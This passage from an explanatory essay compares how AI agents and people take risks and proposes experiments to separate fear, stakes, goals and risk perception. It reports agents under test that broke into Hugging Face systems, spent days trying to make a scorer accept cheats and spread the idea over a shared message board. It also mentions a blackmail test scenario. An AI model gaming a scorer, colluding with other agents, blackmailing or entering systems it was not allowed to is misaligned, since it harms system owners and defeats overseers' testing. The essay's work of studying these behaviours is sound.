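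Having people play Payne's game would give a fairer comparison, but fictional cities may not frighten them much, just as an imaginary loss didn't deter most of Leland and Grafman's healthy participants. A second version of the game could deduct points for every nuclear strike. If the models then stopped using nuclear weapons, the original rules would be the better explanation for their earlier strikes. If people avoided the weapons in both versions and models avoided them only in the second, fear or moral revulsion would become a much more plausible explanation for the difference.

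### Break-ins during tests

Agents have also crossed boundaries outside simulations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents had spent days trying to make the test's scorer accept cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

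The agents were working towards a test score, which gave them a reason to cheat whether or not they could feel fear. An employee in their place might well have held back for fear of losing her job or going to prison. About 1,200 of the agents used a shared message board, so one agent's idea could spread to many others, and their actions don't count as 1,200 separate decisions. At least one agent, quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the activity malicious and declined to take part. That agent had no career to protect either, so the lack of a career can't explain why it refused while others joined.

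We also don't know what people would have done with the same access, goal and message board. METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and working conditions produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigation can narrow down the causes, but it can't rerun the incident with one of them removed. Anthropic came closer to that in its steering experiments, where it changed one emotion pattern in Claude and kept the blackmail scenario the same.

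### Gambles and actions in one experiment

To learn whether measured attitudes predict actions, researchers need to measure the same agents twice, first with gambles and then at work, and do the same with people. The database would suit this well:

1. Recruit a range of agents and a group of database engineers. Give all of them the ladder of delay costs, with its 1% chance of losing $150,000, and record where each one stops testing.
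2. Later, give each of them a copy of the database, the same tools and a series of tickets. Some tickets call for a change with the same 1% risk, and testing it causes a delay of known cost.
3. State the risk in half of these tickets. In the other half, leave it in a log that the agent or engineer has to find.
4. Record whether they open the log, what chance of failure they estimate, whether they consider a test or a backup, what they do, and how many times they try before giving up.
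5. Pay half of the engineers a flat fee and keep their results anonymous. Tell the other half that failures will reduce their pay and that a senior colleague will see their work.

The fifth step matters because nobody can give an agent a career, but an experimenter can remove most of what an engineer stands to lose. If anonymous engineers on a flat fee take the same risks as the agents, and the other engineers take fewer, then stakes explain much of the difference. Other results would point elsewhere:

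| Result | Most likely source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Agents test when the ticket states the risk, but not when it is in the log. Engineers test in both cases. | Agents don't look for the danger |
| Both find the log, but agents give a much lower chance of failure. | Risk perception |
| Both know the odds, and agents skip tests that even anonymous engineers on a flat fee carry out. | Risk attitude, training or professional habits |
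| Agents behave like engineers until a ticket rewards speed. | The agent's goal |

The ladder predicts action if the agents that stop testing early on it also skip tests at work. A handful of models is too few to show this convincingly. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with twenty it has to exceed about 0.44. Even twenty models may provide less evidence than twenty independent ones would, since models from the same company share much of their training.

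The tickets also have to look like ordinary work. An agent that recognises a test may behave unusually well or, if it is aiming for a high score, unusually badly. In PropensityBench, the permitted tool failed every time, which rarely happens in a real job. Most of the tickets here should therefore be routine, and most of the tools should work.

A company that wants to judge a single agent can run a smaller version. It can write 59 varied tickets that each contain a risk the agent has to find, mix them with routine ones and run them all on a copy of the database. If the agent tests first on all 59, the company can be fairly confident that the agent would skip the test on fewer than 5% of similar tickets. If the agent skips some, the company can use the record of what the agent read and considered to decide whether to give it better information, a different goal or fewer permissions.
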